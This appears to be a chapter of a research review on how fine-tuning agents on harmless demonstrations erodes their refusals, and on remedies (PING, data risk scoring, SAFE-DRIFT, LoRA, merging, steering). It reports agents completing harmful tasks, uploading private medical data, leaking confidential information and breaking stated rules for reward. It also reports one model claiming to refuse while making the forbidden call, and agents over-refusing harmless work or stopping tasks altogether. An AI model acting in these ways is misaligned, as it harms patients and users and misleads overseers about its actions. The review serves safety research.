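Question-and-answer data pairs each question with one answer, whereas an agent demonstration records a whole run of the agent's loop, from the user's instruction to the completed task. Training splits the run into steps, so a six-step run gives six training examples. In each example, the prompt *x* contains the instruction, the history and the current page or record, and the desired output *y* is the next action.

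*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) built such data for a hospital records system. A program that already had the clinical rules worked through 401 tasks, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a replacement dose if it was low. The team kept the 354 runs that passed an automatic check, most of which end in an order. The tasks all come from routine clinical protocols, so none gave the agent a reason to decline.

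Other agent datasets also lack examples of agents declining tasks. Developers collect tasks that people want done, and if they keep only the successful runs, they discard any in which the agent declined. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that such material can weaken safety even when agents aren't trained on it. Its agents read records of earlier harmless tasks before starting a new one, and some then did things they had previously avoided. The paper attributes this mainly to the records' focus on carrying out actions.

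### Web and coding agents before and after tuning

Hahm and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea ran the main experiment on tuning itself. They fine-tuned three open models for one epoch on demonstrations of web navigation and, separately, of coding. They also fine-tuned two hosted models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data. All the demonstrations showed ordinary tasks.

Two benchmarks measured ability. WebArena-Lite has 165 ordinary tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. MINT-ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, and the team used 124 of them. The agent solves these tasks by writing code.

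Two more benchmarks measured safety. The team built the first, WebDojo, which has seven mock websites with ten harmful and ten harmless tasks each. The harmful tasks resemble the harmless ones. For example, one task is to buy cocaine and another is to buy bananas. Software checks the web page to see whether the agent completed the task, and searches the reply for set phrases such as "I can't" to see whether it refused. The team tested on 63 of the harmful tasks and used the other seven to develop a remedy. The second benchmark, RedCode-Exec, supplied 2,085 requests to run dangerous code in an isolated environment, such as code that deletes the file holding a system's user accounts.

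The table gives each percentage before and after tuning. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often the agent completed a harmful task that it hadn't refused.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed | Completed if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 31.8 → 7.9 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 35 → 67 |
| Web: GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 28 → 57 |
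| Web: Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 15 → 65 |
| Code: Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 51 → 68 |
| Code: GLM-4 9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 73 → 73 |
| Code: Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 62 → 89 |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 40.1 → 37.0 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 50 → 67 |
| Code: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 19.9 → 3.2 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 63 → 80 |

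Attack success rose in all eight cases, and refusals fell in six. The figures are rough because there were only 63 harmful web tasks, but Llama's rise in attack success is too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are about 15% to 36% before tuning and 50% to 73% after. In one example, a web agent uploaded a file of sensitive medical information even though the page carried a warning against sharing private data.

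The exact effect sizes are uncertain for two reasons. First, the web agents' prompt included an instruction to try their best not to reject the user's demand. This instruction applied before and after tuning, so the comparison is fair, but the starting models might have refused more under a neutral prompt. Second, the paper also reports 76.2% attack success and no refusals for the tuned Llama web agent, and doesn't explain why these figures differ from the first set.

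### Did the starting models only lack the skill?

A model that completes 2.4% of ordinary web tasks can hardly make any purchase, legal or illegal. Its low attack success rate may therefore reflect low capability, in which case tuning didn't remove a safeguard.

After fine-tuning, Llama completed more of the 63 harmful web tasks. Greater skill seems to account for more of the rise than fewer refusals do, though neither explains it alone. The starting model refused 20 tasks, completed 15 and did neither on 28. The tuned agent refused 5, completed 39 and did neither on 19, so it completed 67% of the tasks it didn't refuse, up from 35%. If it had still refused 20 tasks and completed the rest at the new rate, it would have completed about 29. If it had refused 5 and completed the rest at the old rate, it would have completed about 20. These estimates are rough, because the tasks that Llama used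 to refuse may be easier or harder than the others.

For Qwen on web tasks, the objection explains the whole rise. After tuning, Qwen refused 8 tasks, up from 2, but completed 36 harmful tasks, up from 9. An auditor who looked only at refusal rates would have wrongly concluded that tuning made it safer. GLM's refusals barely changed. Neither model refused many tasks before tuning.

The coding results fit the objection less well. GLM completed 73% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, both before and after tuning, so the rise in its attack success matches its drop in refusals almost exactly. Gemini refused far less often after tuning and also became more skilled. GPT-4o-mini refused nearly as often as before, and its rise comes mostly from greater skill. Llama's coding result would be the clearest evidence against the objection, because the paper lists its score on ordinary tasks as 71.77%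 both before and after tuning. However, the paper elsewhere gives 84.3% for the tuned agent, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

A better test of the objection starts with a model that can already do the task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on company-style work. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs using a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing enforced it, and exceeding it let the agent do more real work and earn more reward. The starting model reached the minimum goal in all 48 attempts and broke a rule in 27.1% of them. After training on task reward alone, the model still reached the goal every time but broke a rule in 75.0% of attempts. When Shen subtracted a penalty from the reward for any violation, the rate was 8.3%, and the agent still did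 slightly more work within the limit than the starting model.

Shen designed these tasks to reward breaking the rule, so they are evidence more about badly chosen rewards than about demonstrations. But company data may well contain some tasks like this, and a minority can be enough to teach an agent to break rules. In a run where only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the agent ended up benefiting from violations in 97.9% of attempts.

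Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models short written procedures for ordinary work, without changing their weights, and compared each agent with and without the procedures on the same requests. With the procedures, success on ordinary tasks rose by 10.3 points on average, but the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action also rose. In a closer comparison, 50 of 151 runs that had been safe became unsafe. In 24 of those 50, the agent never finished the harmful task, so a greater ability to finish tasks can't explain them, and an attack success rate would not count them. One agent that had refused to microwave a phone put it in and switched the oven on, even though it had recognised the danger. A hospital that writes procedures for its agent to avoid fine-tuning should therefore run the same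 safety tests as it would after fine-tuning.

The objection affects the choice of remedy, since an agent that has lost its refusals needs them restored, while one that rarely refused in the first place has to be taught to refuse or limited by outside controls. It offers little reassurance about the risk, because the tuned agent completes more harmful tasks in either case.

### PING: choosing the agent's opening words

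Fine-tuned agents seem to keep the information they need to refuse. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the tuned agents, the probe still gave high scores to words such as "hacking tools", but the score turned negative by the last token before the reply. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions. Of 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before, although probes could still detect harmfulness from the models' activations.

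Since the first words of a reply strongly influence the rest, the KAIST team tried writing those words for the agent. The crude version starts every reply with "I can't". With this opening, the tuned Llama agent refused every harmful web task, but it also refused many ordinary ones. Its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on WebArena-Lite and from 84.3% to 46.8% on the household coding tasks.

Their remedy, PING (Prefix Injection Guard), searches for an opening that does less damage. Despite the name it isn't a separate classifier, and it doesn't change the weights. For web agents, the search works as follows:

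1. GPT-4o writes five candidate openings.
2. The tuned agent tries each opening on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks.
3. Each opening gets one score for the share of harmless tasks without a refusal phrase and another for the share of harmful tasks with one. The two add up to at most 2.
4. If the best total so far is at least 1.5, GPT-4o sees the three best openings by total and by each separate score, and writes five more. Otherwise it starts afresh, which keeps the search from settling on a poor early idea.
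5. After 20 rounds, the team uses the opening with the highest total.

About five rounds were enough in practice. The winning openings are bland promises to help with useful tasks and refuse harmful ones. For web agents, the opening begins with a hash sign, so the browser software treats it as a comment and still runs the action that follows.

PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points on average, and by no more than 5 for any agent. With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, and its completion rate on them fell from 61.9% to 9.5%. PING also produced more refusals than a safety instruction in the system prompt or a few worked examples.

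The position of the text matters, at least for some models. When the team optimised a similar text and put it at the end of the user's message, the Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks. That position worked much better on the hosted models, where the team had to use it because they couldn't write the start of the model's reply. GPT-4o-mini's refusals of dangerous code rose from 37.0% to 73.0%, and Gemini's from 3.2% to 69.5%.

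The WebDojo results may overstate how well PING works, because the search used tasks from the same benchmark. The search also rewards refusal phrases, but an agent can write one and still act. In one example from *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a user asked Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model wrote that it could not, but its log includes the forbidden call in the same turn. Llama's low completion rate with PING suggests that most of its web refusals were real, but a hospital should check its own tool logs.

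PING can also work alongside a guard. The team tried Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with the coding agents, and counted a task as refused if either the agent or the guard rejected it. Adding WildGuard to PING raised refusals by 5.3 points on average without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. The gain was 11.3 points for Gemini but only 0.2 for GLM. WildGuard alone had stopped 31.8% of harmful tasks for GLM, so it was evidently stopping tasks that GLM already refused with PING. Even with both PING and WildGuard, the Llama agent refused just 39.1% of the dangerous code requests. A guard that checks every tool call before it runs may do more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such a guard reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, and the agents kept part of their gains on ordinary tasks.

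Other remedies have had worse side effects. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 a safety-reasoning step and an explicit "refuse" tool, without any training. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90%, but the models then refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks. Further safety training can harm a small model more. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), it cut a 4-billion-parameter agent's score on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%.

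### Evidence on clinical and company agents

No published study appears to have trained a clinical or company agent on demonstrations and then measured how its refusals change, though several from 2026 come close.

The clinical studies show that such training works, so hospitals will probably use it. Training on Mantravadi and colleagues' demonstrations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on new tasks from 16.6% to 34.1%. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that a much stronger health model improved from 84.7% to 97.3% after training on synthetic runs that write to patient records.

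Clinical studies often use "safety" to mean the quality of the care. In *CAREAgent* (2026), the safety score for a trained order-writing agent covers factors such as dose, route and allergies. By this standard, greater skill doesn't guarantee greater safety. When *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewarded a medical agent only for correct answers, accuracy rose by 9.5 points and safety by 0.8, which could easily be chance. Rewarding it for staying faithful to its evidence added 13.2 points to safety. Strong general models also make safety errors without domain training. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tested two on simulated emergency-department work. Claude Opus 4.6 missed at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. The study leaves the effect of training to future work.

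One risk for company agents is that they leak confidential information. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than the open ones above, on about 1,000 harmless tool-use runs written by another model. In a scenario that gave the agent a motive to leak, it did so in 15.5% of trials, up from 4.6% before fine-tuning. After training on a public tool-use dataset, the rate was 7.3%. Training on a dataset Dixit made with harmful actions in it raised the rate to about 25%, and removing the harmful steps before training didn't lower it. A company that buys synthetic demonstrations therefore can't make them safe just by deleting the harmful steps. These results come from one model and one version of the scenario, and Dixit warns that small changes in wording could alter them.

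Later training doesn't always undo an agent's safety. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models for safety on simulated tool tasks, then trained them again for helpfulness. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained. Plaut used preference pairs instead of demonstrations, and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak.

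Most of Plaut's tasks are legitimate requests, so they are closer to a hospital's work than WebDojo's drug purchases are. One is a request for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, that doesn't specify the amount. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5 7B filled in a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, it responded with a request for the dose.

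### What the hospital can infer

If the hospital trains its assistant on past orders, it should expect the assistant to get better at filing harmful orders as well as good ones. Refusals may also fall, because the hospital's records will contain few examples of declining. These studies don't show how large either effect would be. PING may restore some refusals of plainly harmful requests, but nobody has shown that it helps when a legitimate order lacks a dose and the assistant should usually ask for it.

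The hospital should test the starting model with the same tools and instructions as the tuned one. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that giving tools to models that read images and text raised their failures to refuse by 5.7 points on average. If the hospital compared the starting model without tools to the tuned model with them, it would wrongly attribute some of the tools' effect to tuning.

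Agents trained with reinforcement learning need extra checks, because a good score on a standard refusal test is weak evidence that they are safe. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that search agents trained this way refused plain harmful requests about as often as before, but that the refusals had become brittle. An agent can also look safe because it has stopped doing its tasks. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), rewards for obeying company policy cut the share of runs that broke the rules from 37.3% to 10.2% for one small agent, but a larger agent trained the same way also made far fewer permitted payments. Mantravadi and colleagues saw an extreme case on an earlier version of their clinical benchmark, where doing nothing was the right answer to 41.7% of tasks. Within 200 training steps, the agent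 had stopped completing any task that required an order.

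## Keeping the agent's refusals: data, training method and repair

A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant can try to preserve the assistant's refusals by choosing the training data carefully, limiting how training changes the weights, or repairing the model afterward. These methods rest on different explanations of why harmless data weakens refusals, and some of those explanations have much better evidence than others.

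### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The simplest explanation is forgetting. A network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier, and a set of discharge letters contains no examples of refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 examples from Alpaca. After five passes, or 25 updates, the success rate of attacks on the model had risen from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model also lost some general knowledge, but this loss was far smaller. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

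The refusals also came back too quickly for the model to have relearned them from scratch. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. They decoded the model's internal state at each layer, just before it wrote its first word. The signal for refusal words still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for compliant words now grew larger.

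In another test, they copied activations from the model before this tuning into the tuned model. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the damage lies in the last layer, because those activations almost completely determine the first word, so copying them was nearly certain to copy the choice too.

The same experiments support a second explanation, that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. When Guo and colleagues made tuned models begin with an apology, attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama given extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version given only 256. Adding a fixed apology doesn't train the model, so it must still have been able to produce the rest of the refusal. Some of the effect would probably appear in any language model,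 though, since instructions rarely follow an apology in ordinary text. And about a third of the harmful requests still succeeded in the second version, so the loss of the opening words explains only part of the damage.

A third explanation is the similarity between the tuning data and the data that originally taught the model to refuse. Developers seldom publish the original safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained models from the base versions of Llama 2. They trained some models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later tuning data, some on the 5,000 least similar, and some on a random 5,000. They measured the similarity of examples by how closely the internal activations they produced pointed in the same direction.

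After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of harmful prompts if its safety data was similar to Alpaca, 41.3% if the data was random, and 39.7% if it was dissimilar. Dissimilar safety data led to fewer unsafe answers than similar data in all eight comparisons on benign tuning data, which also covered a larger model, smaller safety sets and a dataset of chat summaries. The largest gap was 10.3 points. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used 300 prompts, where chance alone can produce a gap of about 8 points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With all 7,774 safety examples, the unsafe rate after Alpaca was 32.3%. A model developer can use the finding about similarity, but a hospital that has never seen the safety data can't compare it with its own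 tuning data.

### Why a safe start may not stay safe

A fourth explanation is geometric. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can move a model's weights along the directions that matter for safety, even when training begins at right angles to all of them. Without this effect, tuning on discharge letters should hardly move the weights along those directions if refusals depend on only a few of them, because two unrelated directions of change in a model with billions of weights are almost always close to right angles.

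Let θ\* be the starting weights and *g* the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, so that training moves the weights along −*g*. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

The first term is movement in a straight line. By assumption, it has almost no component in the safety directions. The second term appears because the gradient itself changes as the weights move, which bends the path. If the bend has a component in the safety directions, movement along them grows with *t*². Near the starting weights, the harm to safety behaviour grows with the square of that movement:

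$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts change when the weights move in each direction. The early damage grows as *t*⁴, the square of *t*², so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. Safety could therefore look stable for a while and then fall quickly.

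The proof covers only early training, and it holds only if the path bends towards the safety directions. Springer and colleagues could not measure this bend in a real model because doing so takes too much computation. Their experiments instead measured how far the finished update had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones in full fine-tuning, but it showed no clear relationship with harmful answers in LoRA. Because the score describes only where the weights ended up, it can't show that they initially avoided the safety directions and turned towards them later.

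Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights during training. They trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on safety preferences. The differences between each copy's weights and the original's gave them a danger direction and a safety direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and recorded how far its weights moved along each direction.

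The weights moved further along the danger direction throughout training, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. An automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid movement, then to below 1 as the movement slowed. The delayed collapse fits the geometric argument, but the rapid early movement fits it less well, since the argument predicts little movement at first and then acceleration. The two teams define their directions differently, so this isn't a direct test of the argument.

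These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence that the model keeps its ability to refuse after fine-tuning is the most useful to a hospital, because it means a repair may need little data and training.

### Choosing the training data

The medical and legal runs showed that the field data comes from doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will do. Its format may be a better predictor. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca's examples into 20 groups by the activations they produced in Llama 2, and the groups corresponded to different question formats. Fine-tuning on 100 list-style examples raised unsafe answers from 3.3% to 69.7%, while fine-tuning on all of Alpaca raised them to only 32.3%.

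A small, uniform dataset can therefore do more harm than a large, varied one. Clinical records call for caution because they are full of medication and problem lists, although these experiments didn't include clinical records.

Wang and colleagues use their danger and safety directions to give every training example a risk score. For an example *z*, they calculate the update Δ*W<sub>m</sub>*(*z*) that one training step on it would make to each weight matrix *m*. They scale each update to the same length, because otherwise examples with short answers get misleadingly high scores. The score is

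$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two changes point the same way, and each *V̂* is one of the two directions scaled to length one. An example scores high if learning from it would push the weights towards the unsafe copy and away from the safer one.

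To check the scores, the team used LoRA to fine-tune a separate model on each of five sets of 1,000 examples, ranging from the riskiest to the safest. The table gives attack success rates after tuning on examples from Dolly.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
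| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Across two datasets, three models and two versions of the danger direction, the rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 cases. Scores from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model also ranked the data correctly for a 32-billion-weight one, so a team could score its data with the smaller model. A simpler method, which rates the text of each example with an existing reward model, separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk sets nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 points against 49.9 for the new score, but it did not reliably order the sets in between.

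The method requires someone to train a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and keep it secure. The comparison also covers only safety. A hospital would need to know whether a model learns the job as well from the low-risk letters as from the risky ones, because the most important routine tasks could also have the highest risk scores.

Guo and colleagues are much less optimistic about selection. They used earlier scoring methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and attack success still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The training settings may explain much of the disagreement, and careful selection probably can't make up for aggressive training. Guo and colleagues trained every weight at ten times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used when they tried full fine-tuning. At that lower rate, even the riskiest set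 gave only 10.7% attack success.

### SAFE-DRIFT and the cost of protection

A risk score considers only safety, whereas a hospital has to weigh safety against learning the task. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, write this trade-off as an optimisation problem. The team supplies a pool of possible training examples, a small target set that represents the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method looks for the weight change Δθ that solves

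$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\le\rho,\qquad \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Now *g* is the gradient on the target task and *F* is the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts. The budget ρ limits how much the answers to those prompts may change, and ε limits the overall size of the update. When both limits apply, the best update points along

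$$-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits. The formula shrinks movement in directions that would disturb protected behaviour. Suppose one direction has a cost of 25 in *F*, another has a cost of 1, and α is 1. The formula divides the first component of *g* by 26 and the second by 2, so the costly direction gets 13 times less weight. SAFE-DRIFT then picks the examples whose combined effect comes closest to this ideal update.

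In the medical experiment, each method selected a quarter of a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions. The model was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and the protected behaviours were truthfulness and resistance to social bias. The comparison methods selected questions at random, by matching the target's word patterns (DSIR), by matching its gradients (LESS) or for variety (Prismatic). The table shows average changes from the starting model over three runs, in percentage points.

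| Selection method | Medical accuracy (MedQA) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Accuracy on bias test (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| DSIR | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| Prismatic | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT lost the least truthfulness, but it also gained the least medical accuracy. For each point of accuracy gained, it lost about 2.5 points of truthfulness, while random selection lost about 2.1. Its smaller loss may therefore come partly from training having less effect overall, which a hospital could also achieve by training for less time. Jung and colleagues attribute the poor trade-off to overlap between the two goals, since 77% of the candidate questions improved medical accuracy partly through directions that also affected the protected behaviours. In their coding experiment, the overlap was 31%,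 and SAFE-DRIFT achieved almost the same gain as random selection.

The method relies on a one-step approximation around the starting weights, and the argument about bending paths is a reason to distrust such approximations. Still, in the medical runs, the predicted change in behaviour closely tracked the measured change as the budget varied (rank correlation 0.967). The main experiments protected truthfulness, fairness, maths and general knowledge. A hospital could put harmful requests in the reference set to protect refusals, but these results don't show how well that would work.

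### Mixing in safety examples

A more direct approach is to put refusals into the training data. Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 3% of the tuning set. With chat summaries as the training data, the additions cut unsafe answers from 29.7% to 2.7%, and the summaries were just as good. With Alpaca, they cut unsafe answers only from 32.3% to 21.7%, possibly because harmful requests resemble Alpaca's instructions more than they resemble a request to summarise a chat. Safety examples helped least with the 100 list-style examples, where 60.7% of answers were unsafe even when the additions amounted to 10% of the set.

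In a variant of this method, the added examples contain a secret phrase, which the operator then includes in every prompt. When these examples made up 1% of the tuning set, unsafe answers fell to 3.7% after tuning on Alpaca and 2.0% after tuning on the summaries. The score for general conversation after tuning on Alpaca fell from 5.96 to 5.26 out of 10. The protection presumably disappears if somebody runs the model without the phrase.

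For a hospital with 8,000 training examples, 3% would be 240. These should be actual refusals, because Paramkusham found that general examples of preferred chatbot answers made attacks succeed more often. It is also sensible to pair each refused request with a similar-sounding harmless one that is properly answered, to limit the kind of false alarms that Lu and colleagues saw. An agent also needs examples in which the right response to an incomplete order is to ask the doctor a question.

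### Limiting what training can change

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning has a large effect in small runs. Guo and colleagues compared them with ASAM, a training method that favors weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It calculates each update from nearby weights where the loss is higher. The table gives attack success rates after five passes through Alpaca examples. Before this training, the rates were 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen.

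| Model and amount of data | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 examples | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

LoRA protected both models at first, but the Llama result shows that the protection can fade as the data grows. Some of the early advantage may exist only because LoRA had learned little from 100 examples. The experiment can't settle this because it measured general knowledge, not success at the new task. The full fine-tuning runs were also unusually destructive. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A hospital would not release such a model, so the full fine-tuning results reflect harsh settings more than a normal clinical project.

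Extra safety training before fine-tuning does not reliably make refusals last, even when the model refuses every harmful test request beforehand. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of Llama on additional refusals until neither complied with any harmful request in the test. After LoRA tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the two models had attack success rates of 24.5% and 11.0%, both worse than the ordinary version's 2.4%.

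Other methods constrain each update directly. SafeGrad, for example, removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety. It is one of many methods in SafeTune, a library by Seth and colleagues that runs the methods and scores them on the same tests. In the SafeTune legal experiment, ordinary tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate from 80.3% to 51.9%. Repeating the tuning with SafeGrad gave a rate of 93.6%, and the model scored 10.1 points higher on professional law questions than after ordinary tuning. Springer and colleagues warn that a fixed set of safety directions goes out of date as the weights change, so a method of this kind has to keep updating the set.

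These results come from single runs, and a refusal rate well above the starting model's may mean that the model now refuses harmless requests too. The choice of method also matters a great deal. Seven other constrained methods, which had looked promising in their original papers, barely did better than unprotected tuning and failed to transfer between model families.

### Repairing a finished model

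Retraining isn't always possible, for example when a hospital has downloaded a tuned model without its data. The available repairs depend on what the hospital can access. More safety training requires examples and computing time. Merging requires the weights of the tuned model and of at least one reference model. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

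Merging is particularly simple for a LoRA model. Multiplying the product of the added matrices, *BA*, by a number λ gives the output *W₀x* + λ*BAx*. This is the tuned model at λ = 1 and the starting model at λ = 0. Values in between give up some of the new skill to keep more of the old behaviour.

Task Arithmetic adds a safety update to the tuned model instead:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{start}})$$

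In SafeTune, θ<sub>aligned</sub> is a copy of the starting model with further preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. If that training raised one weight by 0.10, a strength α of 0.2 raises the same weight in the tuned model by 0.02. SafeMerge checks how closely each layer of the tuned model still matches the safety update and blends back only the layers that have moved too far. Other methods edit single neurons or small circuits, but smaller edits depend more on choosing the right part of the model.

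Unlearning is a different kind of repair. It trains the finished model not to give a set of harmful answers, while a second set of answers preserves its ordinary behaviour. In the legal experiment, Seth and colleagues used unlearning to raise refusals from 51.9% to 82.8%, compared with 72.8% for Task Arithmetic. However, SCRUB, an unlearning-style repair, reduced one model's score on school maths problems to zero, so a repaired model's skills need to be retested as well as its refusals.

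### A clinical assistant before and after repair

Seth and colleagues also repaired their clinical assistant, a Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning gave it a helpful medical manner but cut its refusal rate on HarmBench requests from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. The team applied three repairs, each with its own calibrated setting.

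| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy (MedMCQA) | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task Arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

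SafeMerge gave the best balance, recovering about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench and almost three-quarters of those lost on AdvBench without reducing medical accuracy. Task Arithmetic did equally well on HarmBench. Judging by the percentages, each test seems to have had 200 requests, in which case the gap between the two methods on AdvBench could be due to chance. After repair with RESTA, another form of weight arithmetic, the assistant refused fewer AdvBench requests and had lower medical accuracy than before the repair.

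The repair had to be calibrated to be useful. In a separate run, the team applied Task Arithmetic at full strength, and the model lost much of its general ability, including its ability to refuse. It refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and scored 20.7% on the four-option medical questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

Even the best repair reversed only about half of the loss in refusals. For every 1,000 requests like those in HarmBench, the starting model would fail to refuse 130, the tuned assistant 425 and the repaired assistant 280.

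Individual answers differed in ways the averages don't show. The tuned assistant deflected a request to forge a prescription, while the repaired one clearly refused it. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without a record, the tuned assistant only repeated a stock sentence about regulations. A simple scoring program could count that as compliance or as refusal, although it was neither. The repaired assistant refused this request, but its answers didn't improve for all 18 requests in this closer check.

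A team that repeats this exercise should choose the repair strength using one set of requests and report the result on a different set, or it will overstate the benefit. It should also measure false alarms, which the clinical comparison did not do.

### Steering a credit-risk assistant

SafeTune's other case is the credit-risk assistant that had stopped refusing prompts for unfair lending. A weight repair raised its refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 87.5% to 93.5%, and run-time steering raised them to 97.5%, above the starting model's 91.5%. The assistant's decision-quality score also rose, from 0.524 to 0.622. Strong steering in the later layers damaged the assistant's work, so Seth and colleagues steered more gently in the early layers.

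The repairs did much less to reduce the bank's actual problem, biased justifications in lending. Tuning had raised these from 66.7% to 95.8% of responses to the lending prompts, and they still appeared in 83.3% after both repairs. If the test had 24 prompts, that is only three fewer biased responses than before the repairs.

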